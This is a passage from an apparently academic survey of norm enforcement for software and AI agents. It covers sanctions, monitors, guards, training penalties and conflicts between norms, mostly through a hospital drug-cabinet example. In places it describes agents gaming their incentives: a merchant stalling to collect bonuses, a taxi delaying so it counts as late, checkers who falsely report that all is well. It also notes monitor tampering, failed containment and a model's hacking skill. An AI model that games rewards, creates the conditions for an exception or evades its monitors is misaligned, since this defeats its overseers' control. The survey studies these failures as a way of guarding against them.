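Fines and reputations both depend on agents keeping the same identity. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, note that fines may be impossible to levy if agents can leave a system and rejoin under another name. Agents can shed a bad reputation in the same way. One answer is to hold the principal responsible, since a company is harder to replace than a software account. Polinsky and Shavell find that a firm that expects to pay for the harm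 its employees cause has the right incentive to control them, and the same reasoning applies to a supplier and its software agent. Sanctions can then deter violations by influencing the supplier, even if the agent itself does not respond to them.

The hospital must also decide whether to sanction the release itself or only the resulting harm. Suppose one unauthorised release in a hundred injures a patient and each injury causes a harm of 1,000, so the average harm per release is 10. If the hospital detects a fifth of releases and a fifth of injuries, the fine is 50 for each detected release or 5,000 for each detected injury. Polinsky and Shavell favour sanctioning the act when offenders have limited assets, since a small supplier may be able to pay 50 but not 5,000. Sanctioning the harm is better when nobody can estimate the risk of an act in advance.

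### Who enforces the norms on the enforcer

Somebody has to impose these sanctions. Grossi and colleagues model this by adding an enforcer to their small game. After the agent has moved, the enforcer chooses whether to punish or reward it. Two new norms require the enforcer to punish violations and reward compliance, but it can break both. If it gains nothing by punishing, it may let every violation pass, and the threat of a sanction then does not deter the agent.

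The designer can solve this by giving the enforcer a payoff of 1 for following its norms and 0 for breaking them. The resulting game has the following payoffs, with the agent's first and the enforcer's second.

| | Enforcer follows its norms | Enforcer does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent violates | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The enforcer earns more in the left column whatever the agent does, so the agent can expect the enforcer to follow its norms and does better by complying. The top left cell is the game's only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone.

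This solution has a gap, because someone must pay the enforcer correctly, and that person may be careless or corrupt as well. Grossi and colleagues express the problem in a formula. Let X be the set of norms that the designer wants to implement. Regiment(X) contains the norms in X that the designer has regimented or enforces automatically. Enforce(X) contains X together with the norms that tell enforcers what to do about violations of X. Then

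Implement(X) = Enforce(X \ Regiment(X))

where the backslash means "without". Suppose X contains only N1 and the drawer has no lock. Implementing N1 now requires a second norm, that the security officer suspends any agent that breaks N1. Implementing that norm requires a third, that the hospital's director disciplines an officer who fails to do so, and then a fourth for the director. The series ends only at a level where every remaining norm is regimented or automatic. For example, the software could suspend an agent's access as soon as the monitor reports a violation, leaving the officer nothing to decide.

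On this analysis, regulation needs some regimentation, or something equally automatic, at the top. This weakens the case for regulation only slightly. Even if the officer has no choice about enforcement, the cabinet agent can still open the drawer in an emergency, which was the purpose of regulating N1. But the officer can no longer excuse the agent, unless the software suspends the agent only until someone has reviewed the case.

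Boella and van der Torre, whose work Grossi and colleagues discuss, offer another way to stop the regress, in which enforcers control one another and do not cooperate. If two officers each check the other's decisions, no third level is necessary. In a simple version from the Alice example, an agent called Bob must collect Alice's fine within two seconds or face a sanction that removes Bob from the system. Mutual checking is vulnerable to collusion, since two officers who agree to overlook each other's failures can ignore every violation.

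Alechina and colleagues designed a system in which ordinary agents monitor one another for pay. Agents post content on a website, and some posts break its rules. Posting costs one token, and an agent earns tokens by finding a bad post by another agent. The checker must supply evidence that others can verify with almost no effort. The website discards a bad post before it appears, so the poster loses the benefit of posting but pays no fine.

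When bad posts are accidental and occur with probability b, a checker receives 1/b tokens for each one it finds. If one post in fifty is bad, the reward is 50 tokens, an average of one token per check. Alechina and colleagues prove that with enough sufficiently patient agents there is an equilibrium, up to a small tolerance, in which agents check every post and catch every bad one. In their simulations, the supply of tokens remained stable with as few as 1,000 agents.

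Perfect enforcement is impossible in this system when violations are deliberate, because checkers are paid only for the violations they find. If they caught every bad post, no agent would submit one. Checkers would then earn nothing, so they would stop checking and simply report that all was well, and agents could safely submit bad posts. Alechina and colleagues address this by checking only a random share of posts, chosen after submission. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and a bad post is worth κ if it appears. The system checks posts with probability 1 − 1/κ. For κ = 4, it checks three posts in four, and a bad post is worth ¼ × 4 = 1 on average, the same as a good one. The designer then chooses a tolerable rate of violations, which can be as low as they like but not zero, and pays checkers the inverse of that rate for each discovery. For a rate of 1%, the payment is 100 tokens.

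They also prove that the design can withstand collusion by groups up to a chosen size, which partly answers the worry about mutual checking. The method suits norms whose violations are easy to prove, such as a ban on abusive posts, where the post itself is the evidence. It is less suited to a norm against exaggerating urgency, because a doctor may need an hour to assess a ward agent's claim.

### Choosing norms and sanctions that will work

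With many agents and many norms, a designer can no longer work out the incentives one payoff at a time. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules under which self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants. In *Norm-based mechanism design*, Bulling and Dastani (2016) use it to study whether a given set of norms and sanctions will have the intended effect on rational agents, and whether any set would.

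*Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, by Bulling and Dastani, sets out an earlier version of the theory in full. It describes a norm set as a list of two types of rule. For example, one rule might classify parking without paying as a violation, and another might impose a €50 fine for that violation. The designer lists the preferences the agents might have and specifies acceptable behaviour for each. The norm set succeeds if every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game produces acceptable behaviour.

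Their main result is that checking whether a given norm set works is a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and checking whether a suitable norm set exists is one at the third. The hierarchy ranks problems by difficulty, with NP-complete problems at the first level. A norm set works if, for every combination of strategies, either the resulting behaviour is acceptable or some agent would gain by switching. This condition has the pattern "for every … there is some", which gives the second level. Asking whether any norm set meets the condition puts another "there is some" in front, which gives the third. No known method solves either problem efficiently for large systems in general.

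Bulling and Dastani observe that related problems in game theory are about as hard, so the difficulty is not specific to norms. But because of it, a hospital with dozens of interacting agents cannot expect a general proof that its sanctions will work. The earlier version of the theory also allows a sanction to change any fact that the agents care about, so the designer can steer them in almost arbitrary ways, as Bulling and Dastani acknowledge. They propose limiting which facts sanctions can change and allowing for agents that are insensitive to sanctions.

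### Penalties during training

A designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning has more control over its incentives, because the designer chooses the rewards the agent learns to maximise. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan use this control to penalise violations. They adapt the restraining bolt, which De Giacomo and colleagues introduced in 2019. A normative restraining bolt is a set of formally described violations, each with a penalty that the designer adds to the agent's ordinary reward. Unlike a shield, it does not require a model of the environment in advance.

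The designer first writes a formula for each violation in temporal logic. For N1 and N2, the formulas would be

◇(release ∧ controlled drug ∧ ¬authorised)

◇(emergency request ∧ (¬delivered U deadline))

Here ◇ means "at some moment" and U means "until". The second formula is true if an emergency request arrives and the drug remains undelivered until the deadline passes.

Software then converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states as it reads what happens. The automaton for N2 starts in an idle state and moves to a waiting state when an emergency request arrives. If the agent delivers the drug in time, the automaton returns to idle. If the deadline passes first, it enters a final state that marks a violation, and the agent receives the penalty. The learning algorithm treats the automaton's state as part of the agent's situation, so the agent can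 learn that a pending request calls for different behaviour. At each step, the agent receives

R(s, a) − (the penalties for all violations completed at that step)

where R(s, a) is its ordinary reward for doing a in state s.

Neufeld and colleagues reset the automaton after a violation of a norm like N1 or N2. Without the reset, the agent would keep being penalised for the first violation whatever it did, and a second would bring no further penalty, which is the problem of marginal deterrence again. They also allow exceptions. The designer can excuse unauthorised releases in an emergency by adding a formula for that case with a reward equal to the penalty for breaking N1, so that the two cancel out.

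The original restraining bolt rewarded agents for satisfying a norm. This is a problem for conditional norms, because an agent satisfies "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" whenever it is not at a tree. The agent therefore collects the reward at every step in which it does not break the norm, and can collect more by taking longer.

Neufeld and colleagues work this out for a simulated merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Gathering an item earns 50 points and delivering it earns 100. Points received later count for less, by a factor of 0.9 per step. The norm forbids gathering wood, and the merchant receives a bonus r at every step in which it does not break the norm. Consider three plans:

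- The merchant obeys the norm and takes only ore to market.
- It breaks the norm and takes both wood and ore.
- It stays in a dangerous area, making futile attempts to escape until the episode ends with a loss of 50 points.

The first plan beats the second only if the bonus r exceeds 103.1. It beats the third only if r is below 60.0, because the merchant collects five extra bonuses by stalling. No value of r meets both conditions.

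Replacing the bonus with a penalty removes the conflict. A merchant that obeys the norm now receives nothing extra, however long it takes, so by stalling it would only lose the value of the ore and the 50 points at the end. Any penalty above 103.1, the merchant's gain from the wood (50 + 100 × 0.9⁶), makes the first plan the best of the three. This threshold follows from the deterrence condition with p = 1 and q = 0, since the automaton detects every violation during training and raises no false alarms, provided the system labels events correctly.

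The penalty must still match the gain from breaking the norm. Neufeld and colleagues chose their penalty by trial and error and suggest calculating the minimum automatically in future. If the market's reward for delivering wood rose from 100 to 200, the merchant would gain 156.3 by breaking the norm, and a penalty of 110 would no longer deter it. Blocking the merchant from cutting wood would work whatever the reward.

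## Which norms can be made impossible to break

Blocking an action works whatever the agent stands to gain from it, but a designer can only block what the system controls. Noriega and colleagues illustrate this limit with a bank. The bank can ensure that no customer overdraws an account, because its software stores the balance and can reject any payment that would take it below zero. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because the customer writes it on paper, outside the bank's software. The bank can only refuse the cheque later and penalise the customer. They conclude that designers can regiment what the system's software manipulates, but can only regulate the rest.

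The hospital can regiment N1, which concerns the release of a drug, because the drawer is inside the system. It cannot regiment a norm that every controlled drug reaches the right patient, because once a drug has left the drawer, the hospital's software cannot stop a porter from taking it to the wrong ward or a nurse from giving it to the wrong patient.

Sometimes a designer can control an agent's commands but not their results. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) discusses AI agents that run heating and other building services. Suppose a norm requires a flat to stay above 18 degrees. A verifier placed between the agent and the boiler can block any command that its model of the building predicts would let the flat get colder than that. The temperature may still drop below 18 because someone opens a window, the model is wrong or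 the flat keeps cooling after the verifier blocks a command.

Ghoroghi therefore adds two requirements. After a refusal, a certified fallback controller must take over the heating. After a permitted command, monitoring must continue so that the owner learns of any breach. The second requirement brings back monitoring, which is part of regulation. Ghoroghi also points out that agents in one building share its safety margins. Each permitted command uses up some spare heat or electrical capacity, so agents may race to submit their requests first, and the verifier needs a rule for dividing the margin.

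### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Security researchers have studied which rules a monitor can enforce when it does control the agent's actions. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considers monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems belong to this class. Such a monitor has a record of the steps so far and of the step about to happen, but no information about what the program might do later. Schneider shows that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "x never happens". More exactly, a rule is a safety property if it meets this condition for every run σ, where a run is a sequence of steps:

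If a run σ breaks the rule, then for some i, every run with the same first i steps also breaks it.

N1, which forbids releasing a drug without authorisation, is a safety property because once the agent has broken it, no later action can make the run compliant. The monitor should therefore halt the agent just before an unauthorised release.

A monitor cannot enforce rules of the form "y eventually happens" by blocking actions or halting the agent. Suppose the cabinet agent must eventually return unused drugs to stock, with no deadline. However long it has waited, it may still return them, so there is never a step at which it has broken the rule. Halting the agent would only guarantee that the drugs stay where they are. In Schneider's example of a seller who has received payment, a monitor can block every action except delivery, but the seller can still stop acting.

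Some rules depend on a comparison between possible runs. For example, whether an outsider can work out from the cabinet's public queue which patients receive opioids depends on what the queue would have looked like if they had received something else. A monitor that observes only the actual run cannot determine this. The hospital could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as hiding the queue from everyone. A stricter rule always guarantees compliance with the original, but as Schneider warns, it may also forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, a cabinet that never opens satisfies N1 but also rules out every harmless opening.

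Halting monitors are easy to combine because several running together enforce all their rules at once, but the combined rules may leave the agent with no permitted action.

### Why deadlines resist regimentation

N2 is a safety property because it has a deadline. Once ten minutes have passed without a delivery, no later delivery can repair the violation. A monitor still cannot enforce N2 by halting the agent, because the clock keeps running. Schneider notes that halting would work if the limit counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, since the count would then stop too.

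Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turn this observation into a general test. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and ones that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They then compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three ticks.
- A delivery must follow every request within three ticks.

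A monitor can enforce the login rule. It can prevent neither the failure nor the ticks, but it can refuse every login until enough ticks have passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule. Consider this run:

request, tick, tick, tick

The run complies so far because a delivery could still come before the next tick, so the monitor has to allow it. If the next event is a fourth tick, the violation is complete, and the monitor could not have blocked it. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation becomes irreparable at a controllable event, such as an unauthorised release, and the end of the tenth minute is not controllable.

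The hospital could make N2 impossible to break by disconnecting the channel wards use to send emergency requests, since no request could then be late. Like the cabinet that never opens, this would satisfy the norm but defeat its purpose.

Basin and colleagues show that an algorithm can determine whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can express it, and can construct a monitor to enforce the rule when it is. They also prove that no algorithm can decide enforceability for every rule in the richer class that context-free grammars describe.

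### Monitors that delay or insert actions

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker analyse monitors that can not only halt an agent but also hold back its action, release it later or insert an action on the agent's behalf. They require such a monitor to ensure that whatever reaches the outside world obeys the rule, and to leave a run unchanged if it already obeyed the rule.

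One example is a rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce this rule, but one that can delay actions can. It reports each action to the program as done, but stores it until the program performs the audit, then releases all the stored actions together. If the program never performs the audit, none of its actions take effect outside the program, which the rule allows. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

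Ligatti and colleagues prove that these monitors can enforce every renewal property that allows doing nothing and for which software can check finite runs. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. This class includes every safety property and some, but not all, rules that require something to happen eventually. For example, the rule that an agent must eventually close every drawer it opens is not a renewal property. Suppose the agent always opens the next drawer before closing the previous one. The run obeys the rule because every drawer is eventually closed. But after the first opening, at least one drawer is always open, so the monitor never reaches a point at which it could safely release the actions it has stored.

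Insertion suits N3 well because the hospital's software can send the message to the pharmacist whenever a drug leaves the drawer without authorisation, whatever the agent does. N2 is harder because the monitor would have to deliver the drug. A monitor that could dispense it in the ninth minute would make N2 nearly impossible to break, as long as the drug was in stock and no other norm forbade its release, but the hospital would then depend on the monitor to do the agent's job.

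Ligatti and colleagues also describe actions that a monitor cannot handle in these ways. It cannot pretend to send an email if the agent needs the reply before it can continue, or postpone an action whose effect depends on when it happens, such as giving morphine to a patient in pain. It also cannot insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have. Similarly, no monitor can repair a breach of N1 by supplying the missing authorisation, because only a doctor can sign it.

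### How far ahead a monitor must look

A monitor that checks only the next step can fail to enforce even a simple "never" rule. Suppose a norm forbids a robot from hitting a wall. The robot is moving towards the wall at 3 cells per step, with 4 free cells in front of it. Before each move, it can keep its speed or cut it by 1.

A one-step check lets the robot keep its speed, because moving 3 cells causes no collision and leaves 1 free cell. At the next step, the robot can slow only to 2, so it hits the wall even if it brakes. If it had braked at the first step, it would have moved 2 cells, then 1, and then stopped with 1 cell to spare.

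A robot that starts braking at speed v needs this many free cells:

(v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2

A robot needs 3 free cells to stop from speed 3 and 45 to stop from speed 10. With only 44 free cells, a robot at speed 10 will hit the wall even if it brakes at every step, but not until the ninth step. A monitor that simulates future steps must therefore look further ahead as the robot goes faster.

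The four-step procedure from the railway station example also checks only one step ahead. Its guarantee holds if blocking an action leaves the system in its current state. The robot has momentum, so by the time the monitor detects an imminent violation, blocking the next action can no longer prevent it.

Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015), in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, study the general problem. They represent the system as a finite graph in which every state has at least one next state, so that runs never end. A norm is a formula of temporal logic that singles out the compliant runs. A guard is a function that takes the history so far and returns the next states that it permits. They define three properties of guards:

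- A guard is deadlock-free if it always permits at least one next state after any history that it has itself allowed.
- A deadlock-free guard enforces a norm if every run that it leaves possible complies. (If no run of the system could comply anyway, any such guard counts.)
- The enforcement is perfect if the guard also leaves every compliant run possible.

"Perfect" here means that the guard blocks all violations and nothing else. Grossi and colleagues used "perfect enforcement" to mean that a sanction follows every violation.

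A guard with a limited view may fail even in a very small system. In one of the paper's examples, the system starts in s₀ and can follow either of two paths:

s₀ → s₁ → s₂ → s₃ → s₃ → …

s₀ → s₄ → s₅ → s₅ → …

Only s₃ violates the norm. A guard that looks three steps ahead detects s₃ and permits only s₄. A guard that looks two steps ahead does not detect s₃, so it permits s₁. One step later it detects s₃ but can permit no next step, so the system is stuck. This may only be a nuisance in a program, but it makes a robot crash.

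Alechina and colleagues prove that a guard can enforce any safety norm perfectly if it looks far enough ahead. If the norm is "never x", the guard needs to look ahead no more steps than the number of states in the system. A run that avoids x for that many steps must have visited some state twice, so it can repeat that loop forever without reaching x.

The designer can also list in advance every doomed state, meaning one from which all paths lead to a violation. Computing the list takes time at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. A guard that blocks every move into a listed state then enforces the norm perfectly while checking only one step ahead. Shields rely on a similar calculation. For the robot, the doomed states are those with fewer than v(v − 1)/2 free cells, so a one-step check is enough if it tests for this condition and not just for a collision.

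A guard can also enforce an "eventually" norm, but generally not without blocking some compliant runs. Suppose the agent can either stay in its current state or move to one where y holds, and the norm requires y eventually. A guard that always permits staying lets the agent stay forever. To secure y, the designer has to add a deadline that the norm does not contain. If the guard forces the move after 100 steps, for example, it forbids the compliant run in which the agent moves after 101. However late the deadline is, a later one would block fewer compliant runs.

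This is consistent with Schneider's result, which concerns a halting monitor that has no description of the program's possible futures and a program that can stop. Here the guard has a complete description of the possible futures, and the model assumes that the system always makes another move, so the guard can force a move by blocking all the others. Real agents can often do nothing, and a guard cannot prevent that by refusing commands.

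The method requires a graph of everything the agents might do, and in an open system no designer has one that covers other companies' agents. Even with the graph, checking whether a given guard enforces a given norm is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in all large cases. The method therefore suits small, well-understood systems, such as a braking robot or a medicine cabinet, better than a marketplace.

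### Monitors that cannot see everything

A guard also has to detect what state the system is in. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) examines monitors that cannot tell some states apart. In its main example, the speed limit is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. A speed camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70, so it cannot distinguish a compliant car at 60 from a speeding one at 70.

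The designer can replace the speed limit with either a lenient or a strict rule that the camera can check. The lenient rule forbids a camera reading only if every speed that could have produced it is illegal. The strict rule forbids a reading if any of those speeds is illegal.

| Camera reading | Possible speeds | Lenient version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or less | 60 or 70 | Allowed | Forbidden |
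| More than 70 | 80 | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The lenient version never accuses a driver who kept to the limit, but it misses everyone driving at 70. Alechina and colleagues prefer it because they have sanctions in mind and do not want any agent punished unfairly. They prove that no other norm of the same form that the monitor can check without false accusations detects more violations than the one their method constructs. In the deterrence condition, choosing the lenient version keeps the false alarm rate q at zero but lowers the detection rate p.

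Regimentation needs the strict rule, because otherwise some violations remain possible. But in this example the strict rule forbids all three speeds, so no car may use the road. Poor observation therefore lets some violations go unpunished under regulation with the lenient rule, whereas under regimentation with the strict rule it stops agents from doing things that the norm allows.

The cabinet's lock has the same difficulty when a doctor authorises a request by telephone, because the authorisation does not appear in the record. The lock cannot distinguish that request from one no doctor authorised, so it must either refuse both or grant both and permit violations of N1.

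*Monitoring norms*, a survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, describes two remedies, which are to collect more information or to weaken the norm until the monitor can check it. The hospital could collect more information by having doctors confirm telephone orders with a code that goes straight into the record. On a long motorway, however, accurate cameras along the whole route would cost too much. Alechina and colleagues explain that the authority then has to choose between a few accurate cameras, which in effect limit speed only near each camera, and many cheap ones, which cover more road but apply a cruder limit.

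Other norms need a substitute because no instrument measures what they require. A university may require lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge whether feedback is proper, but it can check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text on each part of the work. A lecturer can pass this check by pasting in filler. An agent can therefore still break the original norm even when the designer has regimented the substitute.

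Finding the best approximation can also be slow. Alechina and colleagues' method takes exponential time in the worst case, and they show that no method can avoid this if a standard assumption in cryptography holds.

### Removing an ability

Developers can also try to prevent violations by making the agent unable to commit them. With a language model this is a matter of degree, because its abilities come from training and developers cannot delete them one at a time.

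*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model it planned to let anyone download, by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3.

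The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because attacking software draws on the same general skill as writing it, which Moonshot wanted to preserve. On a test of coding agents, the released model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

Moonshot made the model less reliable at following the arrows that lead to violations, but left those arrows in the graph. This may stop some attacks, but an attacker who can choose among many flaws needs only one that the model can exploit. The attacker can also use another model, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also free to download and scored 85.7% on the same test.

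Moonshot had few alternatives. A company that runs a model on its own servers can check each request and refuse some. But people who run the model on their own computers can leave out these checks, and Constantin notes that nobody can recall a model after others have downloaded it. The developer can therefore control only what the model learns before its release.

Regimentation also varies in how reliably it prevents violations. Schneider's result assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step and that the program cannot tamper with the monitor. An attempt to block messages fails if the designer overlooks any way of sending them. Containment of AI agents has also failed during testing. So a hospital that locks the drawer still has reason to log what is taken from it.

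## What each design does when norms conflict

Even a lock that never fails does not help when two norms require opposite things. Suppose a ward has made an emergency request for morphine, the ten minutes are almost up, and nobody can reach a doctor. The cabinet agent violates N1 if it releases the morphine and N2 if it waits. The hospital must decide which norm gives way or leave that decision to someone else.

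### When no action is left

Suppose the hospital writes both norms as hard constraints. The agent has two actions, and each constraint removes one of them:

{release, wait} − {release} − {wait} = ∅

The set of permitted actions is empty. A program in this position may stop, but for the cabinet, stopping is the same as waiting, so time passes and the agent violates N2. If the software does anything else, it acts outside its specification, and proofs about the specification no longer apply to what it does.

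The same problem arises for agents that learn. In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) represent an agent's task as a reward to maximise and its norms as a logical formula that its policy (the rule that gives its action in every state) must satisfy. Their algorithm looks for the most rewarding policy that satisfies the formula. If two norms conflict, there may be no such policy, and Makarova and Abbas say that they do not yet deal with conflicts.

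If the hospital regiments only N1, the agent waits, and N1 overrides N2 whenever they conflict. The hospital chose this priority when it fitted the lock, perhaps years earlier and without knowing anything about the patient. That may have been the right choice, for example if doctors almost always answer and false emergencies are common. But the hospital should not then fine the agent for being late, because the agent could not have delivered the drug and so the fine cannot deter anything.

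### Repairing the norms in advance

A designer can search for conflicts before the system runs. A set of norms is conflict-free if, in every state the system can reach, at least one available action violates no norm. When the graph of states is finite, a program can check each state in turn. In the cabinet's graph, it would find the state in which an emergency request for a controlled drug has reached its limit without authorisation. The hospital could then make that state unreachable by keeping a second doctor on call to sign. Where the hospital can afford it, this is the best repair, because it leaves both norms intact. But the second doctor's telephone may also fail, and in an open system nobody has the complete graph to check.

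Another repair is to write an exception into one of the norms. Defeasible deontic logic, which handles rules that hold unless something overrides them, can express N1 and an exception as follows:

controlled drug, no authorisation ⇒ obligatory not to release

emergency, no doctor reachable ⇝ release

The second rule creates no duty to release the drug. It only blocks the prohibition, which leaves the agent free to comply with N2.

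Exceptions need definitions. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) gives the example of a traffic rule that forbids drivers to proceed at a red light but lets them turn right if it is safe. A human driver understands this at once, but a computer also needs a rule that turning right counts as proceeding, and others that define "safe", such as a rule that moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. The hospital would also have to define "emergency" and "no doctor reachable".

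An agent may also learn to create the conditions for an exception. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, trained a simulated taxi under a speed limit that exempted taxis running late with a passenger. In one version, the taxi lost nothing by delaying the pick-up, so it learned to wait until evening, when it counted as late and could drive fast. A cabinet agent with the exception above could similarly gain by calling the doctor too late to get an answer.

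A priority leaves both norms unchanged and determines which one takes precedence when they conflict. If the hospital ranks N2 above N1, the logic derives a duty to deliver the drug and sets the prohibition aside whenever the two clash. A ranking therefore settles conflicts that nobody listed in advance, whereas an exception covers only the case it describes. But the ranking requires delivery both when a patient is dying and when the ward agent has exaggerated the urgency.

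Finally, the designer can add a fallback rule for states in which no permitted action remains. The rule might open the drawer and alert the pharmacist, or pass the decision to a senior nurse, much as AgentSpec can refer a case to a person. Of these two options, only the referral delays the decision until someone knows about the patient, and it works only if that person answers in time.

### The normative supervisor

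Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, developed a fallback that a program can compute for itself. Their normative supervisor, which they introduced in 2021, is a module that checks a trained agent's options before every action:

1. It translates the current state into facts and the norms into rules of defeasible deontic logic.
2. A theorem prover derives which actions the norms forbid.
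3. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the agent picks the best of the rest according to its own policy.
4. If no action remains, the supervisor scores every available action and offers the agent those with the highest score.

To score an action, the supervisor assumes that the agent must take it and counts how many rules still apply and how many the assumption overrides:

score = rules applied − rules defeated

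Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle that Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, used to resolve conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The principle favours the norm that conflicts with the fewest others.

In the cabinet's conflict, N1 forbids releasing the drug and N2, at the tenth minute, forbids waiting. Releasing defeats N1 and leaves N2 in place, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0, and waiting also scores 0. The supervisor then offers both actions, and the agent chooses by its own policy. If the supplier rates the agent by requests served, the agent releases the drug, so the supplier's rating scheme settles a conflict between two of the hospital's norms.

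The score also depends on how the hospital drafts its rules. Suppose it splits N1 into one rule about opioids and another about controlled drugs, both of which cover morphine. Releasing now violates two rules and scores 1 − 2 = −1, while waiting scores 2 − 1 = 1. The agent waits, although the hospital's requirements are the same as before. Counting violations is a reasonable way to choose only if the rules are about equally important and do not overlap.

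Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze and wins by eating all the food pellets, but loses if it runs into either of two randomly wandering ghosts. Eating a power pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and the player can then eat them for 200 points each. The main test added a "vegan" norm that forbids eating ghosts and used an agent trained to hunt them. The table gives averages over 1,000 games.

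| Norms in force | Games won | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 0.043 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts and avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | 0.00 |

The supervisor prevented nearly all violations and barely reduced the number of games won. Its reasoning took about a millisecond per move, or 46 milliseconds on average when it had to score violations. Neufeld and colleagues proved that only two kinds of position force Pac-Man to break the vegan norm: a passage or corner with a scared ghost on either side of it, and a dead end with a scared ghost at the exit. Two ghosts cannot block every way out of a position that has three or more.

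The last two rows show attempts to prevent those positions from arising. If Pac-Man never eats a power pellet, the ghosts are never scared and the conflict disappears, but Pac-Man loses most of its games. One reason is that the pellets became four more obstacles beside which ghosts could trap it. Another is that the agent was not retrained under the new norm, so its policy kept recommending the forbidden move, and it sometimes stood still until a ghost ate it. An agent trained under the norm might have done better. In the last row, the forbidden areas also contained ordinary food pellets, so winning was impossible.

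Whether the supervisor is still regimentation depends on which norm one has in mind. It does not regiment the vegan norm, because Pac-Man can break it. It does regiment a weaker norm, to break the rules only when every available action does so:

□(viol → no compliant action was available)

This guarantee requires the supervisor to predict the results of actions correctly. In one early test, Pac-Man ate a forbidden ghost because both moved onto a power pellet at the same time, a case the rules did not cover. The supervisor also records every forced violation and its circumstances, as a monitor would under regulation, but imposes no sanction.

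The same module can be used in a purely regulatory design. In Neufeld's 2022 version, the supervisor leaves all actions available during training, and the agent is punished for those the supervisor classifies as non-compliant. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested both uses and concluded that each is effective but flawed, and that they work best together.

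### Choosing between penalties

Under regulation, no norm removes an action, so the permitted set never becomes empty. The agent compares penalties instead. Let w₁ be the penalty for breaking N1, w₂ the penalty for breaking N2 and g the credit that the supplier gives the agent for serving a request. If the monitor catches every violation, releasing the drug brings the agent g − w₁ and waiting brings it −w₂. It therefore releases the drug if

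w₂ > w₁ − g

With g = 10, w₁ = 60 and w₂ = 49, releasing brings −50 and waiting brings −49, so the agent waits. If the hospital raises w₂ to 51, waiting becomes worse than releasing, and the patient gets the morphine.

By setting the penalties, the hospital makes a moral decision about whether a patient's pain matters more than a doctor's control over opioids. The conditions for deterrence do not help with that decision, since they only set a minimum for each penalty. On days without a conflict, the agent behaves identically under both settings. It never makes an unauthorised release, which would bring it a net loss of 50, and it delivers on time whenever it has authorisation. The hospital could therefore run the cabinet for years without discovering which choice it had programmed.

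Changing numbers that have nothing to do with morality can also reverse the choice. With w₂ back at 49, the agent releases the drug if the supplier raises its credit from 10 to 12, because releasing then brings −48. It also releases the drug if the credit stays at 10 but the monitor misses one unauthorised release in ten, because the average penalty for breaking N1 falls from 60 to 54 and releasing brings −44.

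Kasenberg and Scheutz, in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017), also resolve conflicts by weighing how serious each violation is, and they require somebody to specify the weights beforehand. They call it debatable whether a future wrong should count for less than a present one, as it does when learning agents discount later rewards and penalties, which they usually do. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a penalty of 60 ten steps from now counts as only about 21, so the agent would choose that later violation over a penalty of 22 now.

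Weights can cancel each other out. Neufeld's 2023 dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround", in which a robot must obey orders and, as a lower priority, protect itself. The robot is sent to fetch selenium from a dangerous deposit, but an inadequate order has weakened the first duty and the robot's high price has strengthened the second. The two duties balance, so the robot circles the deposit endlessly. If obedience had outranked self-protection in all circumstances, the robot would have gone in.

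### From a ranking to penalties

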